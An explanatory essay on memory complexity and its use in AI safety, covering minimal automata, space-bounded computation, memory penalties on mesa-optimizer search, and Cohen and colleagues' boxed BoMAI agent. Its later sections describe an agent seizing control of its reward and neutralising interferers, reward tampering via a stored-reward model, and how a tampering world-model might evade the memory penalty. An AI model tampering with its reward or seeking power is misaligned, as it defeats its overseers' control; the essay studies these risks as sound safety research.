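Two histories therefore share a state exactly when they require the same behaviour in every possible future. An automaton in the same state after two histories will respond identically to whatever comes next, so histories that require different responses to some future need different states. This means an automaton needs at least as many states as there are distinct continuations. Making each continuation a state gives an automaton with exactly that many, because each continuation specifies the next action and each new observation leads to another continuation on the list.

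Tit-for-tat, a strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. After a thousand rounds there are 2^1000 possible records of the other player's moves, but the strategy can continue in only two ways, "cooperate now, then copy" or "defect now, then copy", so it needs only two states, or one bit of memory.

This minimum depends only on behaviour, so the smallest automaton gives a lower limit on the state a network carries. A real network can exceed that limit by any amount, for example by keeping a full record of past moves that has no effect on what it does.

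### A clock that runs for a million steps

A policy that takes action A for T steps and then switches permanently to action B needs T + 1 states if it receives the same observation at every step. After j steps of A, it has T − j left, so each value of j from 0 to T − 1 has a different continuation and needs its own state. "B from now on" needs one more. An automaton with fewer states would return to an earlier state before it could switch, and would then repeat that loop of A's forever.

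When T is one million, the policy needs 1,000,001 states, which a binary counter can distinguish with 20 bits. If each carried bit halves a policy's prior weight, the counter makes the policy about a million times less likely than one that carries nothing. If each state halves the weight instead, the weight falls by a factor with about 300,000 digits. Waiting a billion steps instead of a million adds only ten bits but 999 million states. A penalty on bits could therefore allow a clock that a penalty on states would rule out in practice, which matters for any goal that involves waiting.

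The clock also has a short description. Its program has to include the number T, which takes about 20 bits to write out, or fewer if T is a round number. Most automata of its size need far longer descriptions. Neyman notes that the number of strategies that m states can implement grows exponentially with m log m, so specifying an arbitrary one takes on the order of m log m bits, or about 20 million bits for a million states. The clock needs far fewer because every transition except the last follows the same rule of adding one.

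These figures assume that the policy has to keep the count itself. If each observation includes the date or a step number, the policy can compare it with T and needs only two states, one for each action. The formal definition of KS also supplies the step number. Allender and colleagues give a program a position i and a symbol b, and it has to accept exactly when b is the i-th symbol of x. Because the program doesn't have to write out x in order, it can use less space than the string it describes, but it also doesn't have to keep track of the position. A program for the clock's sequence of actions would only have to compare i with T, which takes a handful of cells. The penalty therefore measures an agent's memory properly only if it is applied to a machine that produces its actions one after another.

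### Memory on average

Some processes behave randomly, so no history fixes what comes next. The corresponding idea is a *causal state*, which groups together all histories that give the same probabilities for every future. In the words of *Thermodynamic Depth of Causal States*, two histories belong together if they leave an observer "equally knowledgeable as to the future". The *statistical complexity* of the process is the entropy of these states, a measure of the average information needed to say which one the process is in:

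C = −Σ π(s) log₂ π(s), over all causal states s

Here π(s) is the long-run share of time that the process spends in state s. *Computational Mechanics* describes the result as the average amount of historical memory that the process stores. This amount is zero for a series of fair coin flips, because past flips don't help predict future ones and so all histories share one state.

A machine's average memory can be much lower than the storage it needs. A process with two causal states, one of which it occupies 1% of the time, needs one bit to record its state but has a statistical complexity of only about 0.08 bits. The million-step clock shows the same gap. After it switches, it stays in its final state forever, so its long-run average is zero. If it took action B once and then started again, it would spend equal time in all 1,000,001 states, and its statistical complexity would be 19.93 bits.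 A penalty on average memory would therefore have little effect on a mode of behaviour that an agent almost never enters.

An agent's average also depends on what the agent observes. *How Quantum Agents Can Change Which Strategies Are More Complex* (2025) extends causal states to systems that respond to inputs, and points out that the long-run share of time spent in each state generally varies with the inputs. The same policy can therefore have low statistical complexity on its training inputs and high statistical complexity on other inputs.

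The causal states are the smallest possible memory only among models in which the current state and the next output together determine the next state. According to *Divergent Predictive States* (2021), they minimise both the number of states and the entropy among such models. *Equality conditions for internal entropies of certain classical and quantum models* (2011) notes that a smaller model sometimes exists if it may also move between hidden states at random. Generating a random process can therefore take less memory than predicting it.

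### Where a network keeps its memory

In a neural network, each of these quantities has a physical location, and the size of that location sets an upper limit on it.

| Part of the system | What it holds | Upper limit in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Weight storage | Number of weights × bits per weight |
| Values in one layer | Working memory within a step | Width of the layer × bits per value |
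| Hidden state of a recurrent or state-space model | Carried state | Number of values × bits per value, however long the input |
| Attention cache of a transformer | Carried state, stored redundantly | Grows with every token |
| Written reasoning | Working memory, and carried state if it stays in view | Number of tokens × log₂ of the vocabulary size |
| An agent's files | Carried state, possibly across episodes | Total size of the files |

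When each layer of a network reads only the layer before it, all information about the input that reaches a later layer must pass through the narrowest layer in between. The widest layer indicates how much the network can hold at once. Cohen and colleagues use the width of the widest hidden layer as a proxy for memory when they compare trained agents. This is a reasonable proxy for working memory capacity, though a network may not use all of that capacity. It does not measure carried state, because a network without recurrence keeps nothing from one step to the next, however wide it is.

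Recurrent networks and state-space models both update a fixed number of values at each new input. With h values of b bits each, the model carries at most hb bits and can be in at most 2^(hb) states. The million-step clock needs only 20 bits, so even a tiny recurrent network has the capacity for it, though training might not find such a precise counter.

A transformer divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, it stores intermediate results in the attention cache and uses them when it processes later tokens. If a transformer has 32 layers and stores 2,048 16-bit numbers per layer for every token, the cache grows by about a million bits per token. But the weights and the text completely determine the cache's contents, so if the vocabulary has 131,072 tokens, each new token can add at most 17 bits of information. One could delete the whole cache and rebuild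 it from the text with extra computation. Most of the cache therefore saves runtime and adds nothing to what the system remembers.

Whether text counts as memory depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. A prompt resembles the read-only input of a Turing machine, which isn't counted as memory. Reasoning that the model writes and later reads is working memory, although the model can only add to it, not erase it. For an agent that acts over many steps, a transcript of earlier observations is state carried between steps, because the environment no longer supplies those observations. Files can outlast the transcript and connect otherwise independent episodes. An agent can therefore have very little memory inside the network and a great deal outside it, where a penalty on hidden units would have no effect.

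Goodfire AI points out that recurrent networks, and transformers that write out their reasoning, can simulate a universal computer with limited time and space, though other architectures may not be able to. This does not establish that random weights favour the same functions as random programs, which the post leaves as a conjecture. Its author found the conjecture harder to prove for transformers than expected.

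### A penalty and a cap

A *memory penalty* lowers a solution's weight for every bit it uses. Cohen and colleagues multiply the weight by a factor β, between 0 and 1, for each bit of space. A *memory cap* forbids solutions above a limit and does not penalize the rest. The million-step clock needs 20 bits, so a penalty with β at one half makes it about a million times less likely. A cap of 64 bits does not affect it, but a cap of 16 bits rules it out, because 16 bits distinguish only 65,536 states and so allow a wait of at most 65,535 steps.

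KS penalizes memory use, but the older and more common definition caps it. *Lecture 9. Resource bounded KC* defines the complexity of x with limits t and s as the length of the shortest program that produces x within time t and space s. Space affects this measure only by excluding programs that need more than s.

Goodfire AI describes a predictor that considers all programs of a fixed length on a computer that has a limited number of work cells and halts after a limited number of steps. Goodfire AI proves that the predictor's total error is at most the error of any program that fits within these limits, plus that program's description length in bits. The bound has no term for memory, so it is the same for two equally long programs that predict equally well, even if one uses a single cell and the other uses nearly all of them.

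In this setup, the fixed maximum on program length favors short programs, even without an explicit penalty on long ones. If the maximum is L bits and a program needs only k of them, the remaining L − k bits can take any value without changing what it computes. The program therefore has 2^(L−k) copies, which give it more prior weight than a longer program. A cap on working memory does not similarly favor programs that use less memory, because unused work cells are blank at the start of every run and create no copies. This difference may be less clear in networks, where ignoring a hidden unit can leave some of its weights free to vary.

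Caps are also more sensitive to details of the computer. Allender and colleagues observe that, under a time limit, changing the universal machine might change the measured complexity enormously. A short program that barely meets the limit on one machine may exceed it on another, and the next program that fits could be much longer. *Improving the Space-Bounded Version of Muchnik's Conditional Complexity Theorem via "Naive" Derandomization* (2010) deals with this for space by letting the limit vary by a constant factor.

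The dimensions of a neural network cap its memory. A recurrent network with 512 hidden values has all 512 whether it uses them or not, and the loss function usually doesn't reward leaving some idle. Any penalty on memory use has to come from another source, such as an added term in the loss or the inductive bias of gradient descent. A cap can still have an effect similar to a penalty once the task fills the available memory. Any bit the network uses for a clock is then unavailable for the task, so its training score falls by an amount that depends on how useful that bit would have been.

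## What a program can do with little memory

A 20-bit counter lets a policy wait a million steps, so a program can run for a long time on very little memory. Complexity theorists have worked out how much a program's time and memory requirements can differ. Their results help predict which kinds of search a memory penalty would and wouldn't discourage.

### Two easy bounds

A fast program cannot use much memory, because each head of a Turing machine moves at most one cell per step and so can visit at most about t cells of its tape in t steps.

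A program that uses little memory can be slow, but only up to a point. A machine's configuration consists of the contents of its work tape, the positions of its heads and the state of its control unit. Since a machine that halts never repeats a configuration, it cannot take more steps than it has configurations. For a machine with a work tape of s one-bit cells, S control states and an input of n symbols, this gives:

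t ≤ 2^s × s × n × S

With 100 cells, 50 control states and an input of 1,000 symbols, the machine could in principle run for about 6 × 10^36 steps before halting. Each further cell roughly doubles this limit. If the memory grows only with the logarithm of the input's length n, the limit is polynomial in n, because 2^(c log₂ n) equals n^c for any constant c. *Lower space bounds for polynomial-time quantum computation* (2026) uses this to conclude that a machine runs in polynomial time because its memory is logarithmic and it never loops.

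The same bound implies that a machine that halts after t steps needs at least about log₂ t bits of memory, less an allowance for its control states and head positions. A penalty of one bit per bit of memory therefore never penalizes a slow program much less than the speed prior variant of Filan and colleagues does. It is lenient only compared with steeper runtime penalties, such as one proportional to the number of steps. Those steeper penalties are the relevant ones here because the argument against deception needs a much larger runtime penalty than the speed priors impose.

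### Saving memory by recomputing

Many programs use far more memory than the minimum because they store results they could recompute when needed. In 1977 Hopcroft, Paul and Valiant showed that, by recomputing results, a machine can reproduce any computation of t steps in about t ÷ log t cells of memory. Williams (2025) proved a much stronger bound in *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space*. For every multitape Turing machine that runs for t steps, another machine does the same job using at most on the order of √(t log t) cells. If t is 2^40, about a trillion, the old bound is about 27 billion cells and the new one about 6.6 million, leaving out constant factors. Most researchers had apparently believed for decades that such a large saving was impossible.

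Williams divides the run into blocks of b steps. During one block, each head stays within b cells of where it started, so the block's outcome depends only on the control state and a few short stretches of tape. Simulating a block requires the results of the block just before it and of the earlier blocks that last visited those stretches. Tracing these dependencies back from the final block gives a tree with up to about t/b levels, and each node holds a value of about b bits. Some blocks appear in the tree many times, and the simulation recomputes them each time.

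The obvious way of evaluating the tree saves no memory, because it holds a b-bit result at each of t/b levels, or t bits in all. Williams uses an algorithm by James Cook and Ian Mertz, which evaluates such a tree using memory proportional to b + (t/b) log b. The algorithm needs one workspace of about b bits, plus about log b bits for each level. Setting b to about √(t log t) balances the two terms and gives the theorem.

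Cook and Mertz save memory by writing new values on top of data that the computation still needs. A simple case is multiplying x by y when the only registers available already hold numbers p and q that must survive. A subroutine can add x to the first register or subtract it again, and another can do the same with y and the second register. The product then follows from:

(p + x)(q + y) − (p + x)q − p(q + y) + pq = xy

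A third register collects the four products one at a time. The old contents cancel out, and subtracting x and y restores the two registers. The method needs no fresh space for x or y, but it has to compute each more than once. The full algorithm does something similar with polynomials that represent the functions at the nodes.

This recomputation takes time. Asadi and Cleve (2026) point out in *Polynomial-Time Almost Log-Space Tree Evaluation by Catalytic Pebbling* that Cook and Mertz's algorithm does not run in polynomial time. Asadi and Cleve's version does, but it uses slightly more memory. For Williams's simulation, the easy bound guarantees only that it finishes within a number of steps exponential in √(t log t), and the simulation is not a practical way to run a trillion-step program.

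A memory penalty does not include that delay. The low-memory version consists of the original program and a simulator of fixed length, so the penalty for a computation of t steps never has to exceed its program length plus a term on the order of √(t log t). Both versions behave identically, so if the penalty selects the slower one, it changes how the agent computes its actions but not its goal.

Williams does not know how to extend the theorem to machines that can jump to any memory address, because a block may then depend on too many earlier ones. The theorem does extend to machines whose sequence of addresses is easy to compute in advance. A neural network's forward pass probably belongs in this class, since its connections are fixed.

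Williams also uses the theorem to prove that some problems a machine can solve in n cells require almost n² steps, however much memory the program uses. Complexity theorists expect much larger gaps between memory and time, but proving that such a problem needs more steps than any fixed power of n would settle the famous open problem of whether the classes P and PSPACE differ.

Williams's bound still appears to be the record. *Improve TIME[t] ⊆ SPACE[sqrt(t log t)]*, an entry in an online list of open problems, still gave it as the best known in August 2026. One preprint had claimed to remove the logarithm, but its author acknowledged an error and withdrew it in January 2026. A tree evaluation algorithm that used only log n space would also remove the logarithm, but in October *Unconditional Separation between LL and CLL* (2026) still gave log n × log log n as the best known. In November,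 *Pushdown Reachability Requires $N^2$ Time on Multitape Turing Machines* (Majumdar, 2026) cited Williams's bound and mentioned no improvement on it.

### Five states and a long program

A branching program is a diagram in which each node checks one input bit and leads to one of two further nodes. If the nodes form layers, the program's *width* is the number of nodes in the largest layer. A program of width 5 has an even smaller memory, less than three bits, because it stores only which of five nodes it has reached. In 1986 David Barrington proved that width-5 programs of polynomial length can compute everything that circuits of logarithmic depth can.

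In Barrington's construction, each instruction reads one input bit and shuffles the five nodes in one of two ways, depending on that bit. A program computes a condition f if its instructions together apply a particular shuffle σ when f is true and leave the nodes in place when f is false. Suppose another program does the same for a condition g with a shuffle τ. To compute "f and g", Barrington runs the program for f, the program for g, a program that undoes σ if f is true, and one that undoes τ if g is true. If either condition is false, the shuffles cancel. If both are true, the nodes undergo σ, τ, σ reversed and τ reversed, which need not cancel because the order of shuffles matters. Barrington chooses σ and τ so that each moves all five nodes around a single cycle and the combined shuffle does too, which lets the construction continue with the next gate.

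"Not" requires changing only one instruction, and "or" can be built from "and" and "not". Each level of gates therefore multiplies the length by at most four, so a circuit of depth d becomes a program of at most 4^d instructions. For a depth of ten, that is about a million instructions. If d is c log₂ n, the limit is n^(2c), which is polynomial in n. The construction fails with four nodes or fewer, because repeated combinations of this kind eventually leave every node where it was.

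A machine that reads each of a million input bits once must keep count to decide whether most of them are ones. Halfway through, it may have seen anywhere from zero to 500,000 ones, and each count requires different behaviour later, so it needs 19 bits of memory. Surprisingly, one of Barrington's programs can do the same task with five nodes per layer by reading the same bits many times. Such a program exists because a logarithmic-depth circuit can compute the majority.

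A memory this small is enough under two conditions. First, the program's current layer is not counted as part of the five-way state. A machine that had to track its own place in a program of polynomial length would need a number of bits proportional to log n. Second, the input must stay available for rereading. An agent that receives each observation once cannot go back to it, so Barrington's theorem does not reduce the state that a policy needs to carry.

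A neural network without recurrence can meet both conditions within one time step. Its layers supply the clock, and extra connections can supply the input again at each layer. A penalty on width alone might therefore do little to restrict what the network computes, because a narrow network can compensate with many more layers. The program would then be longer and take more time to run.

### Why the smallest circuit may not use the least memory

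Circuit size roughly corresponds to total work. Majumdar recounts that a machine that runs for T steps has an equivalent circuit with on the order of T log T gates, and Williams notes that a machine can evaluate a circuit of s gates in s steps times a power of log s. Depth corresponds to parallel time, the number of steps needed if all the gates in a layer operate at once. Width corresponds to the memory needed to evaluate the circuit layer by layer.

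Two circuits with a million gates each can differ greatly in width. One might have 1,000 layers of 1,000 gates, and the other 100,000 layers of ten. A penalty on size is the same for both, but when they are evaluated one layer at a time, storing a layer's output takes 1,000 bits for the first and ten for the second.

Even width measures only the memory needed for that way of evaluating a circuit. Shalunov (2026) proved in *Improved Bounds on the Space Complexity of Circuit Evaluation* that a machine can evaluate any circuit of s gates in space on the order of √(s log s), whatever its width. This is a counterpart of Williams's theorem. Shallow circuits can need much less, because the machine can work backwards from the output gate, remembering at each level which of the gate's two inputs it is evaluating and, if the other is finished, its value. That takes about two bits per level, so a tree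 of two-input gates with 20 levels, which has about a million gates, needs about 40 bits plus the space to look up the wiring.

Minimum circuit size is a poor measure of memory, especially for search, because a circuit cannot loop. A program that examines a hundred million plans one after another reuses the same few memory cells for each. The equivalent circuit, if it simply unrolls the loop, contains a separate set of gates for every plan. Christiano's question about minimal circuits and Hubinger's reply concern a penalty that counts repeated work, so neither settles what a memory penalty would do.

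A measure based on size can even favour circuits that hold more in memory at once. *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* (Jacot, 2026) argues that training a residual network, in which each layer adds a correction to a running vector, approximately minimises the size of a circuit that fits the data. One of the paper's bounds uses a modified size, which raises the number of gates in each layer to the power 2/3, adds up the results and raises the sum to the power 3/2. By this measure, the circuit with 1,000 layers of 1,000 gates scores about 32 million, while the narrow one scores about 316 million. Jacot suspects that the exponent is an artefact of his proof, so this is weak evidence about which circuits training tends to produce.

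### A search eight moves deep

Suppose an agent faces a puzzle that lasts eight moves, with ten options at each move. The possible sequences lead to 10^8 final positions, and the agent's goal is to reach the one with the highest score. A position takes 200 bits to describe and a score takes 16. The agent always sees the current position.

The agent could use a table that stores the best move for every position. If the puzzle can start from any position in the tree, the table needs an entry for each of the 11,111,111 positions where a choice remains. Picking one of ten moves takes about 3.3 bits, so the table needs about 37 million bits of weight storage. Looking up an entry takes very little working memory, since its address fits in 24 bits.

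A breadth-first search generates all positions one move ahead, then all positions two moves ahead, and so on. By the last level it holds 100 million positions, which take up 20 billion bits. If it scored the final positions as they appeared, it would need to hold only the ten million positions from the previous level, but those still take up two billion bits.

A depth-first search follows one sequence of moves to its end, scores the result, then backs up and tries the next. With eight choices among ten options each, it scores 100 million final positions. It has to store the current path, which takes 27 bits, along with the best score so far, the first move that led to it, and one working copy of the position. Together these take about 250 bits, not counting scratch space for scoring.

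| Method | Stored in the weights | Working memory | Final positions scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table | About 37 million bits | About 24 bits | None |
| Breadth-first search | A short program | About 20 billion bits | 100 million |
| Depth-first search | A short program | About 250 bits | 100 million |

The 27-bit path is close to the theoretical minimum, because a process that goes through 100 million cases one at a time needs at least that many configurations. Looking 16 moves ahead would double the path to 54 bits and square the number of final positions, to 10^16.

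If an opponent makes every other move, the search must also store the best score so far at each level, which takes about another 128 bits. Williams gives a higher general figure for depth-first evaluation, which would be 1,280 bits here, because the function at a node might need all ten results at once. This search takes only maximums and minimums, so it can keep just the best result so far. Alpha-beta pruning, a standard shortcut in game programs, skips moves that cannot affect the decision. It adds only a pair of bounds at each level, and with ideal move ordering it would cut the number of final positions from 100 million to 19,999.

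Other shortcuts rely on storage. Suppose the puzzle's outcome depends on which moves the agent makes but not on their order. Then there are only 24,310 different outcomes, and an agent that caches their scores does about 4,100 times fewer evaluations. The cache takes at least 389,000 bits. A prior that adds log₂ t for runtime would lower the caching agent's penalty by only about 12 bits, while a memory penalty would raise it by at least 389,000. A runtime penalty proportional to the number of evaluations would instead strongly favour the cache.

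### Searching with less memory than one candidate

The same approach works for any exhaustive search whose candidates are quick to list and check. A standard example is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. With 100 variables there are about 10^30 assignments, but a program can try them all while storing only the 100-bit assignment it is testing.

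Such a program is extremely slow, though some of the slowness may be avoidable. According to the exponential-time hypothesis, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes time exponential in n. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) describes a proof that the hypothesis is false, which OpenAI published in October 2026. The proof gives an algorithm that takes 2 to the power of a quantity that grows slightly more slowly than n. The hypothesis therefore can't be used to argue that low-memory search must be slow.

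Ben Daniel (2026), in *Randomized, Quantum and Postselected Multitape Time in Deterministic Space t/sqrt(log t)*, uses the mathematics behind that refutation to save memory. A machine makes up to t arbitrary binary choices in t steps, and the task is to count the sequences of choices that lead it to accept. Trying every sequence in turn takes t bits just to store the current one. Ben Daniel computes the exact number in space on the order of t ÷ √(log t), which for large enough t is less than the memory needed to store a single sequence. The saving has no practical effect on a 27-bit path, but it shows that a search over plans does not always need enough memory to hold a whole plan.

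Choosing candidates at random does not help much when memory is very limited. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) reports that OpenAI has also proved that deterministic machines with logarithmic memory can solve every problem that randomised ones can.

### What this implies for mesa-optimizers

A penalty on program length favours search because a short procedure can replace a long list of moves. In the puzzle, depth-first search keeps this advantage over the table when a memory penalty is added, but loses it when a runtime penalty is added instead. If the search program is 10,000 bits long and each bit of working memory adds one to the score, the depth-first search scores about 10,250, the table 37 million and the breadth-first search 20 billion. If each evaluation of a final position adds one instead, the depth-first search scores just over 100 million, while the table still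 scores 37 million.

A learner that minimised length and memory together would therefore be more likely to become a mesa-optimizer than one that minimised length and a steep function of runtime. It would also tend to search by considering candidates one at a time, discarding each after scoring it and recomputing what it needs, with little caching. Methods that keep a large tree of partly explored plans, or many candidate plans side by side, would do badly. This is an inference from the length, memory and runtime that programs need, not an observation about training.

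A penalty on working memory alone would favour the table over depth-first search, because the table needs 24 bits and the search needs 250. A reflex that looks at one feature of the position might need only one bit. The penalty on length rules out the table. Where a few simple rules are enough for good play, they are likely to be shorter than search and use less memory.

The argument also assumes that the agent has time for a slow search. Carlsmith's illustrative network can perform at most 10,000 consecutive steps per input. Even if it could score a final position in one step, it would have to score 10,000 at a time to get through 100 million, and holding that many positions takes two million bits. A network with limited depth therefore cannot take full advantage of depth-first search, and a memory penalty would leave it with a shallower search or none.

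A recurrent network can spread a search over more steps without needing a larger hidden state, and researchers have found planning inside trained recurrent agents. Time and memory are harder to separate in a language model that writes out its reasoning, because the model cannot erase what it has written. A record of 100 million evaluations would take up at least 100 million tokens unless an outside system deleted old tokens. If this text counts as working memory, such a slow search would need a very large amount of it.

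### Does the world-model use up the memory?

The figure of 250 bits assumes a position that fits into 200 bits. An agent in a kitchen or on a road has to predict far more complicated situations. It needs a world-model, which predicts the observations and rewards that follow its actions. One could object that a realistic world-model would use so much working memory that a memory penalty would discourage search after all.

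Much of a world-model can stay in the weights, where the length penalty covers it, because facts such as how objects fall or how drivers react do not change while the agent plans. The agent's working memory has to hold the situation it is imagining and whatever it needs to compute the next one. If the agent imagines a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels with eight bits per channel, one situation takes 98,304 bits. A depth-first search that keeps one image for each of eight levels needs about 786,000 bits, while a breadth-first search would need about ten trillion. The depth-first search could use less memory by keeping only the latest image and replaying the moves from the start each time, but it would then make up to eight predictions per final position instead of a little over one.

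The objection is therefore partly right. Nearly all the memory that such a search uses goes to the imagined situation, and almost none to the path. But an agent without search also has to process images, and if parts of the world are hidden from view, it may have to carry an estimate of them from one step to the next. Only the extra memory that imagining requires counts against search, and it should be measured in bits, not as a percentage of the total. Under a joint penalty, search remains the simpler solution as long as it shortens the program by more bits than it adds to working memory. In the puzzle, replacing the table saves about 37 million bits, far more than the 786,000 bits of images would add. But if reflexes that fit into 50,000 bits worked equally well, a single imagined image would be enough to make search the more complex solution.

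Chance events add much more to a search's running time than to the memory it needs. If each of the eight moves could have six outcomes, storing the path would take 48 bits instead of 27, and the search would need a running average at each level, but the number of final positions would grow from 100 million to about 170 trillion.

An agent can also save memory by modelling the world in less detail. A chess program represents the positions of the pieces but not their appearance. In the kitchen, a planner might keep track of a few objects and ignore the rest of the image. If 200 bits are enough to predict the score, the search needs as little memory as it did in the puzzle. A memory penalty would favour such coarse models, but an agent that plans with one cannot aim at anything its model leaves out.

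## A memory penalty used to make an agent unambitious

Penalizing the memory that an agent's world-model uses might therefore keep the agent from pursuing certain goals. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) designed an agent around this idea in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* and proved, under two assumptions, that it probably ends up with no reason to seek power in the outside world. Cohen and colleagues revised the penalty in a longer 2021 paper. No other formal safety result appears to depend on a memory penalty.

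### An agent in a sealed room

A sufficiently powerful reinforcement learning agent could abandon its task and seize control of whatever delivers its reward. It could then give itself the maximum reward for as long as nobody interfered, so it would have a reason to neutralise anyone who might. Cohen and colleagues argue that Hutter's theoretical agent, AIXI, would do this if it could. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about its environment, so it would learn that its reward depends on which key someone presses on a certain computer.

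Cohen and colleagues' own design, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. BoMAI acts by printing text on a screen, and the operator types back an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. An episode ends after a fixed number of these exchanges. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends early and every remaining reward is zero. No information can leave while the door is shut. The proposed room is a glass box inside two concrete ones, with near-vacuums between them and a Faraday cage around the outside. Cohen and colleagues think a nation or a large company could afford it.

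BoMAI chooses its actions only to maximise the reward of the current episode. It cannot affect the outside world until the door opens, and by then the operator has given all of that episode's rewards. Power over the outside world would therefore not increase the reward it is maximising.

BoMAI learns how its environment works by starting with a prior over world-models and updating it by Bayes' rule. At the start of each episode, it picks the most probable model to plan with. In some episodes a human mentor chooses the actions instead, and this is more likely when BoMAI expects to learn more from the mentor. Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of calling on the mentor falls to zero, and that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would. The proof assumes that the true environment is among BoMAI's candidate models. Satisfying this assumption takes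 so many candidates that no real computer could run the agent.

### Given reward and stored reward

When the door opens, the episode's rewards are numbers in the computer's memory, where someone could still change them. BoMAI might therefore consider two models of its reward, one in which the reward is the number the operator gives and another in which it is the number the computer stores.

If nobody has ever altered the memory, the two models have made the same predictions at every step. Their predictions differ for actions BoMAI has not tried, such as persuading the operator to leave the room and then start a process that eventually changes the stored number. The given-reward model predicts no benefit from this, while the stored-reward model may predict the maximum reward. An agent that plans with the stored-reward model therefore has a reason to influence the outside world, even though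 it seeks reward only in the current episode.

As with the original CoinRun levels, the choice between the candidates has to come from the prior. But BoMAI is already programmed to maximise reward, so the remaining question is what counts as reward.

The ambiguity also arises outside sealed rooms. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* points out that in reinforcement learning theory the source of reward is outside the agent's environment, but the computer that stores a generalist agent's rewards is part of that environment. It also cites evidence that frontier models can perform weak forms of reward tampering in contrived scenarios.

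### A machine with two work tapes

In BoMAI's prior, each world-model is a Turing machine that writes observations and rewards. It reads actions from one tape and random bits from another, moving only forward along both. It also has two work tapes for its calculations, one with a fixed length of ℓ cells and one with unlimited length.

During an episode, the machine can write predictions, but its head on the unlimited tape cannot move, so it has to work almost entirely on the short tape. Between episodes, it can use the unlimited tape freely but cannot write predictions.

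Because of this division, the machine can put off modelling the outside world. Nothing BoMAI does in the room can affect the outside until the door opens, so an accurate model can treat the outside as frozen during the episode and update it afterwards on the unlimited tape. If a model instead predicts that the current episode's rewards depend on what BoMAI's actions will cause outside, it has to work out those events before it writes the reward, using only the short tape.

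The prior gives a machine with S control states a weight proportional to:

β^(ℓ + log₂ S) ÷ (S² × N)

Here β is a number between 0 and 1, and N is the number of different machines with S states. The exponent is the memory available within an episode. Suppose β is one half, predicting the room takes a million cells, and tracking the events that could lead to tampering takes another 20. The given-reward model then starts with odds of about a million to one over the stored-reward model, other things being equal.

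Dividing by N adds a penalty on description length, because it takes log₂ N bits to pick one machine out of N. The prior therefore penalizes both description length and memory, and β determines how heavily memory counts. An extra cell lowers the prior as much as one extra bit of description when β is 1/2, and as much as ten extra bits when β is 1/1,024. The prior does not penalize runtime or memory used between episodes. The 2019 version penalized only the tape's length for memory, and left open how the weight depended on the rest of the machine.

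### Why the chosen model is eventually benign

Cohen and colleagues call a world-model *benign* if its predicted rewards match some feature of the real world under every possible sequence of actions, and that feature does not depend on outside events caused by the current episode's actions. The reward that the operator gives is such a feature, but a stored number that someone outside might change before BoMAI's next action is not.

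The *Space Requirements Assumption* is that, for small enough ε, every world-model that is nearly perfect but not benign uses more memory than μ, a perfectly accurate world-model. A model is nearly perfect if, on the path BoMAI actually takes, its probabilities for the whole future differ from μ's by at most ε.

The proof first combines all models that use more memory than μ into one model that takes the weighted average of their predictions. As β approaches zero, the weight of this mixture becomes negligible compared with μ's. Suppose μ starts with odds of more than c to one.

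The mixture can overtake μ only if it assigns the observed data more than c times the probability that μ does. If μ is accurate, the chance that this ever happens is at most 1/c, just as a gambler making fair bets has at most a 1/c chance of ever multiplying the stake by c. So with probability at least 1 − 1/c, BoMAI never chooses a model that uses more memory than μ.

An earlier theorem by Hutter implies that the chosen model eventually becomes nearly perfect on the path BoMAI takes. By the assumption, any such model that is not benign uses more memory than μ, so the previous step has probably excluded it. The probability that every model BoMAI chooses from some episode onwards is benign therefore approaches 1 as β approaches zero.

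The assumption is the only part of the proof that concerns safety. The same steps would exclude models with any other property that takes extra memory. The assumption also implies that μ is benign, since μ cannot use more memory than itself. The assumption therefore fails if the rewards BoMAI receives can depend on later events in the outside world. Cohen and colleagues separately assume that nobody has tampered with the computer.

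### Ten environments from a leaderboard

To see whether larger environments take more memory to model, Cohen and colleagues used OpenAI Gym, a collection of simulated tasks such as balancing a pole or landing a spacecraft. They looked at neural-network agents that scored above the median on a public leaderboard in September 2019. For each task, they picked the agent whose widest hidden layer was narrowest and used that width as a proxy for memory. They used state dimension, the number of values that describe an environment's state, as a proxy for the environment's size. They left out tasks where the agent sees raw pixels.

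| Environment | State dimension | Network width |
|---|---|---|
| MountainCarContinuous | 2 | 20 |
| Pendulum | 3 | 8 |
| Cartpole | 4 | 24 |
| Acrobot | 6 | 64 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 64 |
| LunarLanderContinuous | 8 | 128 |
| Walker2d | 11 | 64 |
| Ant | 11 | 110 |
| BipedalWalker | 24 | 400 |
| BipedalWalkerHardcore | 24 | 1,600 |

Width generally rises with state dimension. The two BipedalWalker tasks have the same state dimension, but the network for the harder one is four times as wide, so task difficulty also seems to matter. People chose these widths by hand, and a network that works at a width of 64 might work just as well at 20.

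The comparison tests the assumption only loosely. The networks choose actions, whereas the assumption is about models that predict observations and rewards. The comparison also uses a series of unrelated tasks, while the assumption concerns one room, modelled with or without the events outside. Cohen and colleagues suggest comparing an environment with a larger one that contains it, but they found no existing data of that kind. They present their results as a sign that researchers can test the assumption, not as proof of it. Even a general trend would not be enough, because a single non-benign model that predicted well and used no more memory than μ would make the assumption false.

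### Must a tampering model use more memory?

The intuition behind the assumption is that every accurate model has to represent the room, and representing outside events as well takes extra cells. As β approaches zero, even one extra cell is enough to exclude a model. Compression alone does not undermine this, because a benign model can use the same compression methods as a non-benign one, and the proof works for any perfectly accurate μ, including the one that uses the least memory.

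Since runtime isn't penalized, a model could save memory by recomputing results instead of storing them. The one-way tapes limit this, because the machine cannot reread an action or a random bit and so has to store any that it will need again. Williams's low-memory simulation relies on rereading the input. However, a model could still recompute anything that follows by fixed rules from a stored starting point. It could also use the cells that hold the state of the room as working space and restore them afterwards, as in Cook and Mertz's algorithm. Modelling outside events may therefore take much less extra memory than their complexity suggests.

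Simulating the outside world may not take any extra tape, because the penalty depends on the tape's length, not on how much of it is in use at a given moment. Suppose a model needs a million cells to work out what the operator will type, but only 100,000 to remember the state of the room between steps. Once it has written the operator's reply, it has 900,000 cells free until the next step. If a simulation of the outside world fits into them, the model can use it to predict the reward without a longer tape.

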